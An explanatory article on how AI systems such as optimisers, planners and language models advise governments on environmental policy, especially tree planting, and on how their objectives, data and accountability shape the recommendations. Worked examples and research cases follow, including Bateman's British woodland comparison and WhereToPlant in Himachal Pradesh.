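# AI advice to governments on environmental policy: how precise recommendations are made, checked and answered for

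## What AI advice on environmental policy is, and what accountability requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) advice on environmental policy is the use of AI systems to recommend what a public body should do about land, water, air or wildlife: where to plant woodland, which river barriers to remove, how much to pay a farmer for keeping a field wet. The term "AI adviser" covers any AI system whose output is a recommendation to a public body that keeps the power to decide. Tree planting is the best-documented case. A recommendation might read as follows (the district and all the figures are invented):

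> Plant 1,200 hectares of new woodland in Northmoor district by 31 March 2032, none of it on peat. The mix should be 50 per cent sessile oak, 30 per cent downy birch and 20 per cent Scots pine. Offer landowners £450 per hectare per year for 15 years.

This advice is precise because it specifies the place, area, species, price and date. An official can calculate the maximum cost (1,200 × £450 × 15, or £8.1 million), and an inspector can visit in April 2032 and measure what has been planted. Advice to "expand native woodland with suitable incentives" allows neither, since almost any result would be consistent with it. But precise advice may not be accurate. The 1,200 hectares may be the central estimate of a forecast ranging from 700 to 1,900, and the recommendation would look the same if that range were twice as wide.

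### Four kinds of system

Four kinds of system can produce such a recommendation, and they differ in how much of the choice they make.

A predictive model estimates the effects of an action. Its developers fit it to past records. It might estimate how much carbon a hectare will hold after thirty years, given the soil, rainfall and species, or the chance that a landowner will accept an offer of £450. If the underlying scientific model is too slow to run thousands of times, a fast statistical approximation called an emulator can replace it. Somebody still has to compare the forecasts and choose what to do.

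A spatial optimiser compares plans by treating the district as a list of parcels, each with a benefit b and a cost c, and searching for the set with the largest total benefit within the budget B. With x equal to 1 for a parcel in the plan and 0 for a parcel outside it, the optimiser maximises Σbx subject to Σcx ≤ B. The total benefit is the objective, and the budget and the ban on planting peat are constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet. Suppose that parcel A would store 900 tonnes of carbon for £60,000, parcel B 700 tonnes for £50,000 and parcel C 600 tonnes for £40,000, and that the budget is £100,000. The best plan is A and C, which would store 1,500 tonnes and use the whole budget. If a new survey then corrects the soil map to show peat on A, the best plan becomes B and C, which would store 1,300 tonnes for £90,000.

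A reinforcement-learning planner suits decisions that come in sequence. Planting schemes run for years, and what a ministry should offer in the third year depends on how many landowners signed up in the first two. The planner is trained on a simulation of the district. In each simulated year it observes the area planted, money left and recent uptake, takes an action such as setting the payment, and receives a score, called the reward. Over many thousands of simulated runs it learns a rule that earns a high total reward. Its advice can therefore be conditional, such as offering £450 now and £520 next year if landowners sign up fewer than 150 hectares. Because the planner can't be trained on thousands of runs in a real district, the quality of its rule depends on how accurate the simulation is.

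A language model is an AI system trained on text that can also operate other software, so it can run any of these tools for an official. The official types a question in ordinary words, and the model retrieves the soil map, runs the optimiser and drafts the briefing. This opens the tools to people who could not have used them directly. It also creates a new problem, because readers cannot tell from the text whether a figure was calculated by the optimiser or generated by the language model without any calculation.

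*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of AI in sustainability research into three broader categories: collecting and generating data, prediction, and assisting decisions. The data category matters because AI is often used well before any recommendation exists, for instance when software turns satellite images into a map of existing tree cover.

### From data to landowner

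A tree-planting scheme based on AI advice depends on a chain that runs from data, such as a soil map, through the model, its recommendation, the official and the minister to the landowner. Somebody makes a choice at every stage. An agency decides which survey to use and how old it can be. Developers decide what the model should maximise. An analyst picks one plan out of several that score almost equally well, and may leave out the range around the forecast. The official decides what to check and what to put before the minister, who approves the scheme and commits the money.

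The landowner decides last and can refuse. *AI-enhanced decision support systems for treescapes in the UK*, a research summary from the University of Exeter, identifies this reliance on private uptake as one reason why it is uncertain how much carbon a planting policy will remove. The figure of 1,200 hectares in the Northmoor example is partly a prediction of how several hundred landowners will respond to a letter.

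An error can pass through every stage of the chain. If an outdated map records deep peat as ordinary soil, the optimiser may select the parcel, the briefing will include it, the minister will approve it and a farmer will accept public money to plant it. Everyone after the mapmaker may have acted reasonably on the information they had. It is then unclear who should answer for the result, so a definition of accountability has to be exact enough to help identify who that is.

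### What accountability requires

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens observes that the word is often used more broadly, as general praise for good government, which makes it hard to establish whether any particular official is accountable.

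In Bovens's definition, the actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must feel obliged to give an account and must give it to a specific forum, so a press release addressed to everybody does not count. Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition should include consequences, and some regard reporting, justifying and debating as sufficient. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. Consequences may also be indirect, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

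Neither transparency nor consultation meets this definition of accountability, though governments often offer them in its name. Transparency is a precondition, but publishing a model's code holds nobody to account unless some forum examines it. Consultation gives people influence before a decision, whereas accountability requires examining conduct afterwards.

Applied to Northmoor, the definition covers several relationships. The official answers to the minister, the minister answers to parliament, and the department answers to the auditors and the courts. A company that supplied the model answers to the department as far as its contract provides. The AI adviser is not one of the accountable parties. It can generate text that reads like a justification, but nobody can dismiss it, fine it or vote it out of office. The obligation to explain therefore stays with people, who can only meet it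 if they can find out why the recommendation was 1,200 hectares and not 800.

### When advice settles the decision

In law, the line between advice and decision is fairly clear. A decision commits money or changes somebody's rights, while advice does neither. US federal agencies apply a version of this line when they classify their AI systems, by asking whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes how one regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is piloting generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. The EPA says this is not the principal basis for its decisions, so it does not classify the use as high-impact.

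In practice the line is harder to maintain, partly because the advice is precise. A complete plan leaves an official little to do except accept or reject it, whereas vague advice requires them to supply the missing judgement. Amending a complete plan is awkward because the numbers depend on each other. If the minister raises the Northmoor payment from £450 to £500, the same £8.1 million pays for 1,080 hectares, and the higher price will also change how many landowners apply, so somebody has to run the model again. An official who cannot do that before a deadline has a strong incentive to leave the figures alone. Sometimes the law also limits judgement by prescribing a particular model, as Dutch rules do with AERIUS, which calculates nitrogen deposition for permits.

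Carter Farmer, the EPA's chief information officer, tells staff that they probably should not use AI on subjects outside their expertise, because it can be "very convincingly wrong" and a non-expert will struggle to validate the output (FedScoop, *EPA piloting AI on 'everything,' but experts still needed for highest levels*). If he is right, a human signature on a decision is weak evidence that a human made it. The law professor Bridget Dooling goes further and calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". She would rather see algorithms brought into a process that people run, and does not oppose the technology itself.

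Any fair assessment of AI advice has to compare it with how governments make policy without AI. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls from her time inside the British government watching four men in Downing Street produce a position overnight for announcement the next morning. She also cites a £3.7 billion probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The reform paid contractors by results, although data on reoffending took two years to arrive and could not be attributed to any one contractor. Gilbert is arguing for the use of AI, and two bad cases do not show how policy is usually made, but they weaken the assumption that an AI adviser would displace careful, well-tested advice. A precise recommendation at least gives critics a definite claim to challenge, provided they can see how the adviser reached it.

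### What governments use today

Public records show many uses of AI in environmental administration, but far fewer that resemble the Northmoor recommendation. The EPA's records are the most detailed, because US law and presidential orders require the agency to publish a list of its AI uses. Its page, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, lists 10 February 2026 as the first release date of the 2025 list. The page defines a use case broadly enough to include almost any AI that supports the agency's work, from planning software to a chat assistant.

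The 2025 inventory has 82 items, and National Law Review finds that practical adoption is "much more aspirational than real". Many of the current uses are routine, such as scheduling, comparing documents and answering helpdesk queries, and the total includes pilots, systems awaiting deployment and systems already retired. Very few items carry a high-impact label:

| Use | Stage | EPA's classification |
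|---|---|---|
| Choosing which large generators of hazardous waste to inspect first | Deployed | High-impact |
| Reviewing documents, photographs and videos for breaches of lead-paint rules | Pre-deployment | High-impact |
| Searching surveillance footage for investigators | Pilot | Presumed high-impact, but not determined to be so |

All three high-impact uses concern enforcement. The uses closest to policy advice are not classed as high-impact. One deployed system ranks scientific papers for review when the agency revises its national air quality standards. It does not recommend a standard, but it affects which evidence the reviewers read first, at an early stage of the process where few outsiders would think to look.

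E&E News' *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* (2025) reported 103 entries on an internal EPA list of AI systems, up from the 17 that the agency had reported in December 2024. Some of the 103 existed only as concepts, so the increase is stronger evidence of the agency's ambitions than of its actual use of AI.

The nearest thing to the Northmoor adviser is a British research project, ADD-TREES. Researchers at the University of Exeter and University College London are building "digital twins", computer replicas of real landscapes on which users can try out planting plans. NetZeroPlus' *ADD-TREES* lists the environment department, Defra, among the project's users, along with the Ministry of Defence, the National Trust and Network Rail, and links the work to a government target of half a million hectares of new trees. The project received £2 million, and according to University of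 Exeter's *Pioneering project to help drive UK's commitment to reach Net Zero*, its tools should show which locations and species best suit new planting. The project's leader, Danny Williamson, stresses that the tools must also quantify and communicate their uncertainty. Defra staff joined other partners at a workshop in Exeter to help develop the tools (NetZeroPlus, 2024). This is evidence that Defra is helping to shape an adviser, but it does not establish that the department has set a planting target or a payment based on an adviser's recommendations.

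### Why governments need regional numbers

Demand for this sort of calculation is growing, whether or not the tools are ready. The clearest source is the European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation, in force since August 2024, which requires each of the 27 member states to write a national restoration plan. The plan must quantify the areas to be restored, include indicative maps of where they might lie, and set out the timing of the measures, the money they need and the support for people they affect. Governments must also "aim to optimise the ecological, economic and social functions of ecosystems". This resembles an optimisation problem, but the instruction assigns no weights to the three functions. The European Commission's *Nature Restoration Regulation Implementation* page offers states templates, data models and reference data for the task.

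Drafts were due on 1 September 2026. According to Eunews' *Twenty EU countries do not have a draft of the Nature Restoration* (2026), seven countries met the deadline (Austria, Bulgaria, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) and twenty missed it. Commission officials said they would rather help the late countries finish than immediately begin infringement proceedings. France submitted its draft on 9 October.

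The drafts contain many figures. Infobae's *España plantará 3,5 millones de árboles para ayudar a la restauración* (2026) reported that Spain proposes measures on 3,241 square kilometres of forest before 2030 and, on a first estimate, 3.5 million new trees. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the three billion trees that the EU wants by 2030. At a thousand trees to the hectare they would cover about 35 square kilometres, so most of the forest measures must involve managing land in other ways. France's draft covers 5 million hectares of forest, but *66 700 hectares à restaurer en mer* (2026) describes gaps in it. The part on free-flowing rivers will wait until a revision in 2031, and the government could identify only 8,400 hectares of projects already planned for drained peatland. The government puts the cost at €4.6 to €5.2 billion a year and has found about €3.1 billion of it.

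Some ministries also lacked analysts. Bulgaria tendered for outside experts, but a legal challenge prevented it from signing a contract in time, and ministry staff prepared the draft plan with other public bodies, according to Novinata.bg's *България представи пред ЕК проекта на Националния план за възстановяване на природата*. A ministry in that position has an obvious use for an AI adviser but few people to spare for checking its output. The plans are evidence of that need, but they do not show that any government has yet used AI to meet it.

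The Commission will next assess the draft plans, including their numbers. It has six months from receiving each draft and may send observations, which it has promised to publish. The government then has six months to finalise its plan and must give reasons for not addressing any observation. In Bovens's terms, the state is the actor and the Commission is the forum. The European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026) makes explicit that member states are responsible for the content of their plans, and they remain responsible if a figure came from a model. France expects its assessment in March 2027 and aims to have a final plan by September.

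## Deciding what the adviser should aim for

An optimiser needs an objective before it can recommend anything, and somebody has to write it. The EU's restoration law leaves that job to national governments. Writing the objective is a political act. It also tends to fix much of the answer before the software runs, as a small region shows (the region and its figures are invented):

| Land | Area available | Cost per hectare per year | Effect of planting, per hectare per year | Cost per tonne removed |
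|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upland peat | 10,000 ha | £150 | Emits 1 tonne of CO₂ | No removal |
| Valley farmland | 6,000 ha | £600 | Removes 8 tonnes | £75 |
| Town edge | 2,000 ha | £420 | Removes 6 tonnes | £70 |

Suppose the minister asks for 10,000 hectares to be planted as cheaply as possible. The optimiser picks only peat, the cheapest land. The plan costs £1.5 million a year. It also emits 10,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year, because planting dries the soil.

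If the instruction is to remove 40,000 tonnes a year at least cost, the optimiser selects land in order of cost per tonne. It takes all 2,000 hectares at the town edge (12,000 tonnes for £840,000) and then 3,500 hectares in the valley (28,000 tonnes for £2.1 million), for a total of 5,500 hectares and £2.94 million. The two plans use the same maps, prices and software but have no land in common.

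Combining the instructions does not fix the problem. The cheapest way to plant 10,000 hectares and also remove 40,000 tonnes is to plant the whole town edge, plus 4,000 hectares each of valley and peat, for £3.84 million. The extra £900,000 pays for peat planting that emits 4,000 tonnes, and for 500 more hectares of valley to cancel those emissions. If the minister then bans planting on peat, only 8,000 hectares remain and no plan can meet the area target. The adviser should report this and leave the minister to decide which condition to relax.

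Real targets are often areas, perhaps because hectares are easy to count. A UK government impact assessment, for example, models a target of 16.5 per cent tree canopy and woodland cover by 2050. Such targets then shape the tools used to model policy. *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* (2024), a statistics paper, includes an emulator of how British landowners respond to planting subsidies. The underlying simulator takes five payment levels and a total budget, and the emulator predicts the hectares planted over 150 years. The paper considers only total area, noting that UK law contains targets. That is reasonable for demonstrating a statistical method, but an official who used such a tool to choose between payments could not tell whether the new woodland would store carbon or release it.

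### Two million hectares, placed three ways

*How to make land use policy decisions* (Bateman, Binner and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this matters at national scale. It compares three ways of placing roughly 2 million hectares of new woodland in Great Britain, an area taken from an earlier national assessment of ecosystems. Its benchmark for carbon is removing 13 million tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2050, which the Royal Society had judged consistent with the UK's net zero commitment. The tool used, Natural Environment Valuation, is a spatial optimiser that draws on linked models of farm profits, tree growth, greenhouse gases, recreation and breeding birds, and puts a money value on everything except the birds.

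A flat-rate payment offers every farmer the same subsidy per hectare, and those who earn least from farming accept first, so planting clusters in the Scottish Highlands, the Welsh mountains and the Pennines. Trees grow poorly on much of this land and dry out its peat, so the scheme as a whole releases carbon. The subsidies cost more than £430 million a year, and the net benefits still come to nearly £900 million, partly because people use new woods near cities such as London and Manchester for recreation. Bateman and colleagues remark that a decision-maker who saw only the subsidy and net benefit figures might well approve the scheme.

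The stakeholder scenario came from an exercise involving government departments, businesses, campaign groups and researchers. Of the six scenarios it produced, Bateman and colleagues used the one judged most beneficial. This scenario avoids peat and, partly for fairness between regions, spreads woodland thinly across most of the country, including the productive farmland of lowland England. Trees grow well there and carbon storage far exceeds the target, but compensating the farmers costs nearly twice as much as the flat-rate scheme.

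In the third approach, the optimiser chose the locations with the greatest estimated net benefit for a plan that had to cover about 2 million hectares and remove the 13 million tonnes. This moved planting towards the edges of cities, where more people would visit. The researchers then ran the optimiser again without either condition. Where they give only a ratio, the table below converts it into an approximate sum. All values are in 2013 prices.

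| Plan | Subsidy per year | Net benefit per year | Carbon | Bird diversity compared with flat-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate payment, 2 million ha | Over £430m | Nearly £900m | Net emissions | – |
| Stakeholder scenario, 2 million ha | About £850m | About £300m | Well above target | Lower |
| Targeted by benefits, 2 million ha | About £650m | About £1,350m | Meets target | Similar |
| Targeted, no area or carbon condition, just over 100,000 ha | About £65m | £1,673m | Misses target | Highest of the four |

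The targeted plan was bound to beat the stakeholder scenario on net benefit, because both satisfy the area and carbon conditions and the optimiser searched for the highest net benefit among plans that do, using the same models that later scored the results. The comparison does show the size of the gap, which is more than fourfold. The money values are less stable than the table suggests. *How and where to plant Britain's new woodlands*, Bateman's evidence to British MPs, put grants open to all areas at a loss of £66 million a year and grants aimed at the best areas at a gain of £546 million. Targeting does better in both analyses, but untargeted grants make a loss in the evidence to MPs and a large gain in the table.

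### Why the best-value plan misses the climate target

With no conditions to meet, the optimiser plants a parcel only if the trees are worth more than the farming they replace:

net benefit = carbon + recreation + timber − lost farm output

Few places pass this test. Recreation is worth a great deal close to a city, but land there is limited, and a second wood draws some of its visitors from the first. Once just over 100,000 hectares are planted, further planting costs more than it is worth. Planting 2 million hectares multiplies the subsidy by ten but raises the non-market benefits by only about a fifth.

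The formula counts carbon only at a price per tonne and leaves out the legal commitment to reach net zero, so the optimiser drops the target wherever that price doesn't cover the cost. The same thing happens in the invented region, where whoever sets the carbon price in effect sets the planting target. At £72 a tonne, counting no other benefits, a town-edge hectare is worth £432 and costs £420, while a valley hectare is worth £576 and costs £600, so the best plan is 2,000 hectares. At £80 a tonne, valley hectares are worth planting too, and the best plan is 8,000 hectares, which removes five times as much carbon.

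Ministers would reasonably ask what keeping the climate target costs, but two statements by Bateman and colleagues imply conflicting answers. They state that the plan that meets the target delivers over 98 per cent of the maximum net benefit, which would put the cost at about £33 million a year. They also describe the plan as 50 per cent better than the flat-rate scheme, which would make it worth about £1,350 million a year, or 81 per cent of the maximum, and put the cost at over £300 million a year. None of the four plans keeps the carbon target but drops the 2 million hectares, so comparing them cannot show how much of the cost is due to the area target alone. In the invented region, the area target added £900,000 to the cost and removed no extra carbon.

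### What the objective leaves out

The British analysis does not count the emissions from growing food abroad to replace what the planted land used to produce. If each valley hectare in the invented region caused 2 tonnes of such emissions, the £2.94 million plan would remove 33,000 tonnes instead of 40,000. The omission favours plans that use productive farmland, especially the stakeholder scenario and, to a lesser degree, the targeted plan. Bateman and colleagues say they are working on this.

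The same boundary problem affects wildlife. Binner, Addicott and colleagues (2025), in *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity*, judged British land-use options by their effects on species in Britain and worldwide. They conclude that policy has favoured "sharing", where wildlife and farming use the same land, while the evidence supports "sparing", which sets some land aside for nature.

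Biodiversity has no price in the British tool because economists lack robust ways to value it. The researchers measured it separately, after the optimiser had chosen the sites. It therefore had zero weight in the search, and the optimiser would have selected a plan that brought one more pound of benefit, however many birds were lost. The targeted plan was no worse for birds than the flat-rate one, but nothing in the objective ensured that. Every plan showed a decline from today's levels, largely because of climate change.

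An adviser may be able to give biodiversity some weight without losing much carbon capture. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* describes simulations with CAPTAIN, a program that uses AI to choose conservation sites. Even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity led to much better results for threatened species, with only slightly less carbon captured. These gains are simulated and depend on how the program measures biodiversity.

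Bateman and colleagues used Simpson's Index, calculated for breeding birds. In its usual form this is the probability that two birds picked at random belong to different species. It takes no account of which species they are: if woodland birds new to an area replaced its curlews and lapwings in equal numbers, the index would not change. Other measures have different blind spots:

- Species richness counts the species in a place. Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, reviews its limitations and judges it a poor metric for many policy questions, despite its dominance in conservation science.
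- The Species Threat Abatement and Restoration metric (STAR) concentrates on species at risk. According to *LIFE*, a paper proposing an alternative, it treats species in the "Least Concern" category as having no extinction risk, so it cannot register harm to them.
- The percentage of land protected is the simplest of all. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025), in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure*, point out that the easiest way to protect 30 per cent of a country is to protect its cheapest land. Their simulations suggest that simplistic metrics can lead to significantly lower benefits for nature.

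An official could settle all this and still not recognise the objective in the finished software. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) reports that an earlier version of CAPTAIN, a reinforcement-learning planner, calculated its reward by combining a score for changes in extinction risk with a penalty for accumulated cost. The total budget is a separate hard limit. Within it, the planner can allow more extinction risk to save money, and the size of the penalty determines how much extra risk it allows for a given saving. The original reward suited one training method but worked badly with another, so engineers may have good technical reasons to rewrite a formula that a ministry believed it had approved.

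### One best plan or every acceptable plan

Danny Williamson, who leads the ADD-TREES project, thinks searching for the best plan is the wrong approach. In *Why ADD-TREES?*, he argues that optimisation "can only be right if you have the true objective function", meaning one that covers every consequence the decision-maker cares about. No tool will ever have that. He would have the software find all the decisions that meet certain targets, such as net zero, and let the decision-maker explore them. *Building decision support tools for Net Zero without disempowering decision makers* (2025), a talk on this approach, calls it inverting the decision problem. Users set the levels they want for carbon and other services, and can adjust them as they see what becomes possible. The University of Exeter supports letting them adjust because decision-makers may not know in advance which trade-offs they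 would accept.

In the invented region, the cheapest way to remove 40,000 tonnes uses the whole town edge and costs £2.94 million. Planting 5,000 hectares of valley and leaving the town edge alone removes the same amount for £3 million. The 2 per cent difference is well within the error of any forecast of what landowners will accept. A council would choose the first plan if it wants woods near houses, or the second if it needs the town edge for housing. If the optimiser returns only the cheapest plan, the council won't see that the alternative costs almost the same.

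There is still a good case for a single ranked answer. A ministry with a fixed budget and thousands of applications has to rank them, and the US Conservation Reserve Program does so with an index of environmental benefits. A published formula gives a rejected applicant a reason and lets an auditor repeat the calculation. An official who picks freely from a hundred acceptable plans may pick the one that suits a marginal constituency, and nothing in the software would show it. Targets are also crude, because a plan that removes 39,900 tonnes and just misses the target would be excluded even at half the price. The natural capital approach, as Cho (2025) describes it, avoids this by valuing the services of trees in money, comparing that value with the income from other uses of the land, and choosing the configuration with the highest net benefits.

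Williamson puts the number of UK land parcels at more than 2.5 million, so nobody could list every plan that meets a target. The software has to select a few dozen to display, and the rule for selecting them is another hidden choice.

Some plans can be discarded without settling anyone's priorities, because another plan is better in one respect and no worse in the rest. The remaining plans form an efficiency frontier. *Landscape efficiency frontiers for biodiversity, climate mitigation and net economic value* calculates such frontiers for 146 countries. It finds that better land use could raise net economic value by more than $350 billion, or over 80 per cent, with no loss of biodiversity or climate mitigation. If that is even roughly right, optimisers can help a great deal before anyone has to agree on how to weight the objectives. Once a plan is on the frontier, any gain in one objective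 means a loss in another, and Williamson's objection applies in full.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Williamson himself worked on the British comparison, which describes its tool as an aid to policymakers and stakeholders, not a replacement for them. A sensible compromise is for the adviser to return the cheapest plan that meets the targets, along with varied alternatives that cost nearly the same.

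### What the commission should state

Bateman and colleagues conclude that all the aims of a policy need explicit agreement. The place to record that agreement is a written commission, which the responsible official signs before the adviser runs. For the invented region it might read:

> Find plans that remove at least 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2050, after subtracting emissions from soil and from food grown elsewhere to replace lost output. Spend no more than £4 million a year. Plant nothing on peat. Report the area planted, but do not aim for a particular area. Report the effects on each bird species, and do not convert them into money. Return the cheapest plan and ten contrasting plans that cost at most 5 per cent more. If no plan qualifies, report which conditions conflict and by how much.

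The document commissioning the advice should give the source of each condition, because a minister can relax a preference but not a statute. It should list the prices and weights in the objective, above all the carbon price, and name the person who approved them. It should also list anything the adviser cannot quantify and note which plans the omission is likely to favour.

The period over which the adviser counts carbon needs the same care. Bateman and colleagues found that a forest's carbon balance is sensitive to this period, because trees grow slowly and soil carbon takes decades to settle. The period also affects the choice of species. In their projections to the 2060s, warmer and drier summers slow the growth of Sitka spruce, Britain's most widely planted commercial conifer, across the country, while oak grows faster in the lowlands. An adviser told to count carbon only to 2040 could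 recommend spruce on land where oak would do better over the life of the woodland.

The developers should attach the formula they actually used and record every later change to it. If they adjust a penalty to make training work, the official who signed the commission has to approve the new version, because the change may alter which land the adviser recommends.

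## Setting planting targets region by region

Once an official has signed the commission, the adviser can calculate how much to plant and where. It removes land where trees should not go, predicts how well trees would survive and grow on the rest, estimates the effects on carbon and water, and then selects sites until the plan meets the target. Each step relies on the one before, so an error in the first map will affect the final number of hectares unless somebody catches it.

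### Excluding unsuitable land

The first step is to make a suitability map. *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation* (Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 earlier maps of where forest could return. Mapmakers generally define forest, map where it could grow, remove land that is already wooded or physically unavailable, and often remove land where planting would do harm. Yet four well-known global maps put the available area at anywhere from 678 million to 2,509 million hectares, and all four agree on only 23 million. One reason is that some mapmakers treat pasture as available and others exclude it.

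Fesenmyer and colleagues then made a stricter map of their own:

| Land remaining | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| Land that could support at least 60 per cent tree cover and seldom burns | 2,242 |
| After removing existing forest, open water, bare ground and permanent ice | 305 |
| After also removing cropland, built-up land, peat, wetland and places where dark tree cover would warm the climate | 195 |

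About 98 million people live on those 195 million hectares. Restricting planting to countries with secure land tenure leaves 116 million hectares, and restricting it to countries where people can influence decisions leaves 121 million. Excluding land within an hour's walk of very deprived communities, which may depend on it for food and fuel, leaves 158 million. Applying all three conditions together leaves only 90 million hectares.

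These totals depend heavily on what counts as forest. Lowering the threshold from 60 per cent tree cover to 50 raises the total from 195 million hectares to about 265 million. A threshold of 30 per cent, with looser biomass limits and no allowance for fire, raises it to 1,135 million. Using different maps of existing forest or cropland changes the global total by less than 7 per cent but makes a substantial difference in some places. These local differences matter more for a regional target than for a global one, because errors in other regions don't offset them.

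*Land availability and policy commitments limit global climate mitigation from forestation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) estimates that 389 million hectares are available for forestation, twice the other study's figure. The ecologist Susan Cook-Patton worked on both studies, but Wang and colleagues also count new forest on land that has had none in recent history, and they apply different exclusions, including one for places where trees would worsen water shortages.

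The researchers then compared suitable land with government pledges. Countries have pledged about 230 million hectares of new forest for 2021 to 2030, but only 120 million of that fits within the suitable area. In 57 of 105 countries, the pledge exceeds the suitable area. Balzter (2025), in *Trees alone won't save us*, cites the study's figures for Ethiopia, which pledged 10.2 million hectares but has about 0.5 million hectares of suitable land.

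Ethiopia's pledge may still be achievable despite the twentyfold gap, because the two figures may measure different things. Wang and colleagues exclude savanna, where many African pledges probably fall. Balzter points out that they also exclude agroforestry, the growing of trees on working farmland. A government that counts fruit trees among crops could restore far more than 0.5 million hectares. But if it plans to plant dense forest on savanna, choosing better sites won't help much, because rainfall is low, animals eat the saplings, and frequent fires kill most of the rest before they are tall enough to survive. Josep Canadell, a co-author of the study, told Mongabay that global assessments "often come with a profound lack of ecological understanding".

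A regional target needs finer maps. India's forest policy of 1988 aimed to put two-thirds of the Indian Himalayas under tree cover. Eos' *The Limits to Tree Planting in the Indian Himalayas* describes how the forest officer Pushpendra Rana and colleagues built a model that excluded grassland, snow, farmland, infrastructure and high ground. They found that only a third of the state of Himachal Pradesh could feasibly be forested. *To Tree or Not to Tree*, by Brown, Homfray and Bright, describes official British maps that show where planting is likely to run into risks or regulatory constraints. It also describes Ecological Site Classification, a tool that estimates how well more than 60 tree species suit a given site. According to the *Project Bioforce report*, foresters use the tool hundreds of times a day, so Britain would have an established way to check an AI adviser's choice of species.

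In the invented region, this step excludes the 10,000 hectares of upland peat, leaving 2,000 hectares at the town edge and 6,000 in the valley.

### Predicting survival

A government can meet a planting target and still end up with little forest. Between January 2016 and July 2019, the forest department of Himachal Pradesh spent $5.67 million on 2,024 plantations for which full records exist. Such budget records are usually secret, but these became public because a state legislator asked about the spending and state law obliged the department to answer.

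In *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya* (2022), Rana, Fleischman and colleagues used the records to estimate how much of the money was likely to be wasted. They trained a combination of machine-learning models on 16,674 blocks of state forest to identify which conditions, such as soil, climate, grazing and nearby population, were associated with a loss of tree cover between 2003 and 2015. They then applied the combined model to the plantations and estimated that 60 per cent of the spending was in places where tree cover was more likely than not to decline. If that share held, the state would waste $100.4 million of the $167.4 million it was expected to spend between 2020 and 2030.

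The forecast counts all spending as wasted where the predicted chance of loss is above 50 per cent, and none where it is below. Weighting the spending by the predicted chance of loss instead, using the midpoint of each published band, makes little difference, giving about 55 per cent wasted, or $92 million. A bigger weakness is that the model classified only 64 per cent of forest blocks correctly and was trained on losses in whole blocks of forest rather than in individual plantations. But the budget records also suggest waste, and they don't depend on the model. Some 38 per cent of the money went to forest that already had more than 40 per cent canopy cover, where extra trees add little.

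Rana then helped to develop WhereToPlant, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram for choosing better sites. According to Mongabay-India, a forest guard or a member of a village women's group sends a location and receives a star rating and a score from 0 to 100 for the chance that a sapling planted there will grow into a tree. The chatbot uses a grid of 795,000 seven-hectare tiles covering the whole state. Seven machine-learning models estimate sapling survival in each tile from more than 300 variables, including soil, elevation, climate and past vegetation.

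In the 2025 monsoon season the department planted about 3,000 hectares, according to records that are still incomplete. It used WhereToPlant to help choose the sites for more than 500 of those hectares, at over 250 locations. The average location was about two hectares, less than a third of the size of the tile that WhereToPlant scored. A tile with a good score can include a slope that is bad for planting, so someone still has to inspect each site on foot.

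Rana puts the tool's accuracy at 87 per cent, but that figure needs explaining before anyone relies on it. Users report whether they agree with a score, and the developers use their answers to update the models. This may catch obvious mistakes, but a user's opinion on planting day doesn't show whether the tree survived. Debojyoti Chakraborty, a forest scientist in Austria who has worked on similar tools, says a survival score is of limited use without advice on species. Rana agrees, and his team hopes to test a species feature by the end of the year. Plantwise, a separate tool for the Western Ghats in southern India, already recommends species. Its developers fitted its models to 14,067 recorded locations of 368 plants.

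Survival changes the arithmetic in the invented region. The 5,500-hectare plan for removing 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year assumed that every planted hectare would become woodland. Suppose that only 80 per cent of hectares survive at the town edge and 70 per cent in the valley. The average planted hectare then removes 4.8 tonnes instead of 6 at the town edge and 5.6 instead of 8 in the valley, and the plan removes only 29,200 tonnes. To reach 40,000 the region needs:

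town edge: 2,000 × 4.8 = 9,600 tonnes

valley: (40,000 − 9,600) ÷ 5.6 = about 5,430 hectares

total: about 7,430 hectares

Landowners are paid for planting whether or not the trees survive, so the cost rises from £2.94 million to £4.10 million a year. That exceeds the £4 million limit in the commission, and the adviser has to report the conflict. If survival in the valley is 60 per cent, no budget is large enough, because planting all 8,000 available hectares would remove only 38,400 tonnes.

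These sums leave out emissions from growing the lost food elsewhere, which the commission also told the adviser to subtract. Subtracting the 2 tonnes per valley hectare used earlier would put the target out of reach, even with 70 per cent survival.

### Predicting growth in a single field

Trees that survive grow at different rates, and the models that predict their growth are slow because they simulate how a forest takes up light, water and carbon over decades. ADD-TREES, the British project, has to cover more than 2.5 million parcels of land. If one run took an hour, a single computer would need 285 years to simulate each parcel once, for one species and one future climate.

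An emulator avoids most of this work. A statistician runs the slow model a few hundred times, with inputs that cover the range of soils, climates and species, and fits a function to the results. A common type, the Gaussian process, gives a prediction and a margin of error, which widens further from the inputs already run. At an hour each, 400 runs would take about 17 days, and the emulator could then estimate the model's result for each parcel in a fraction of a second.

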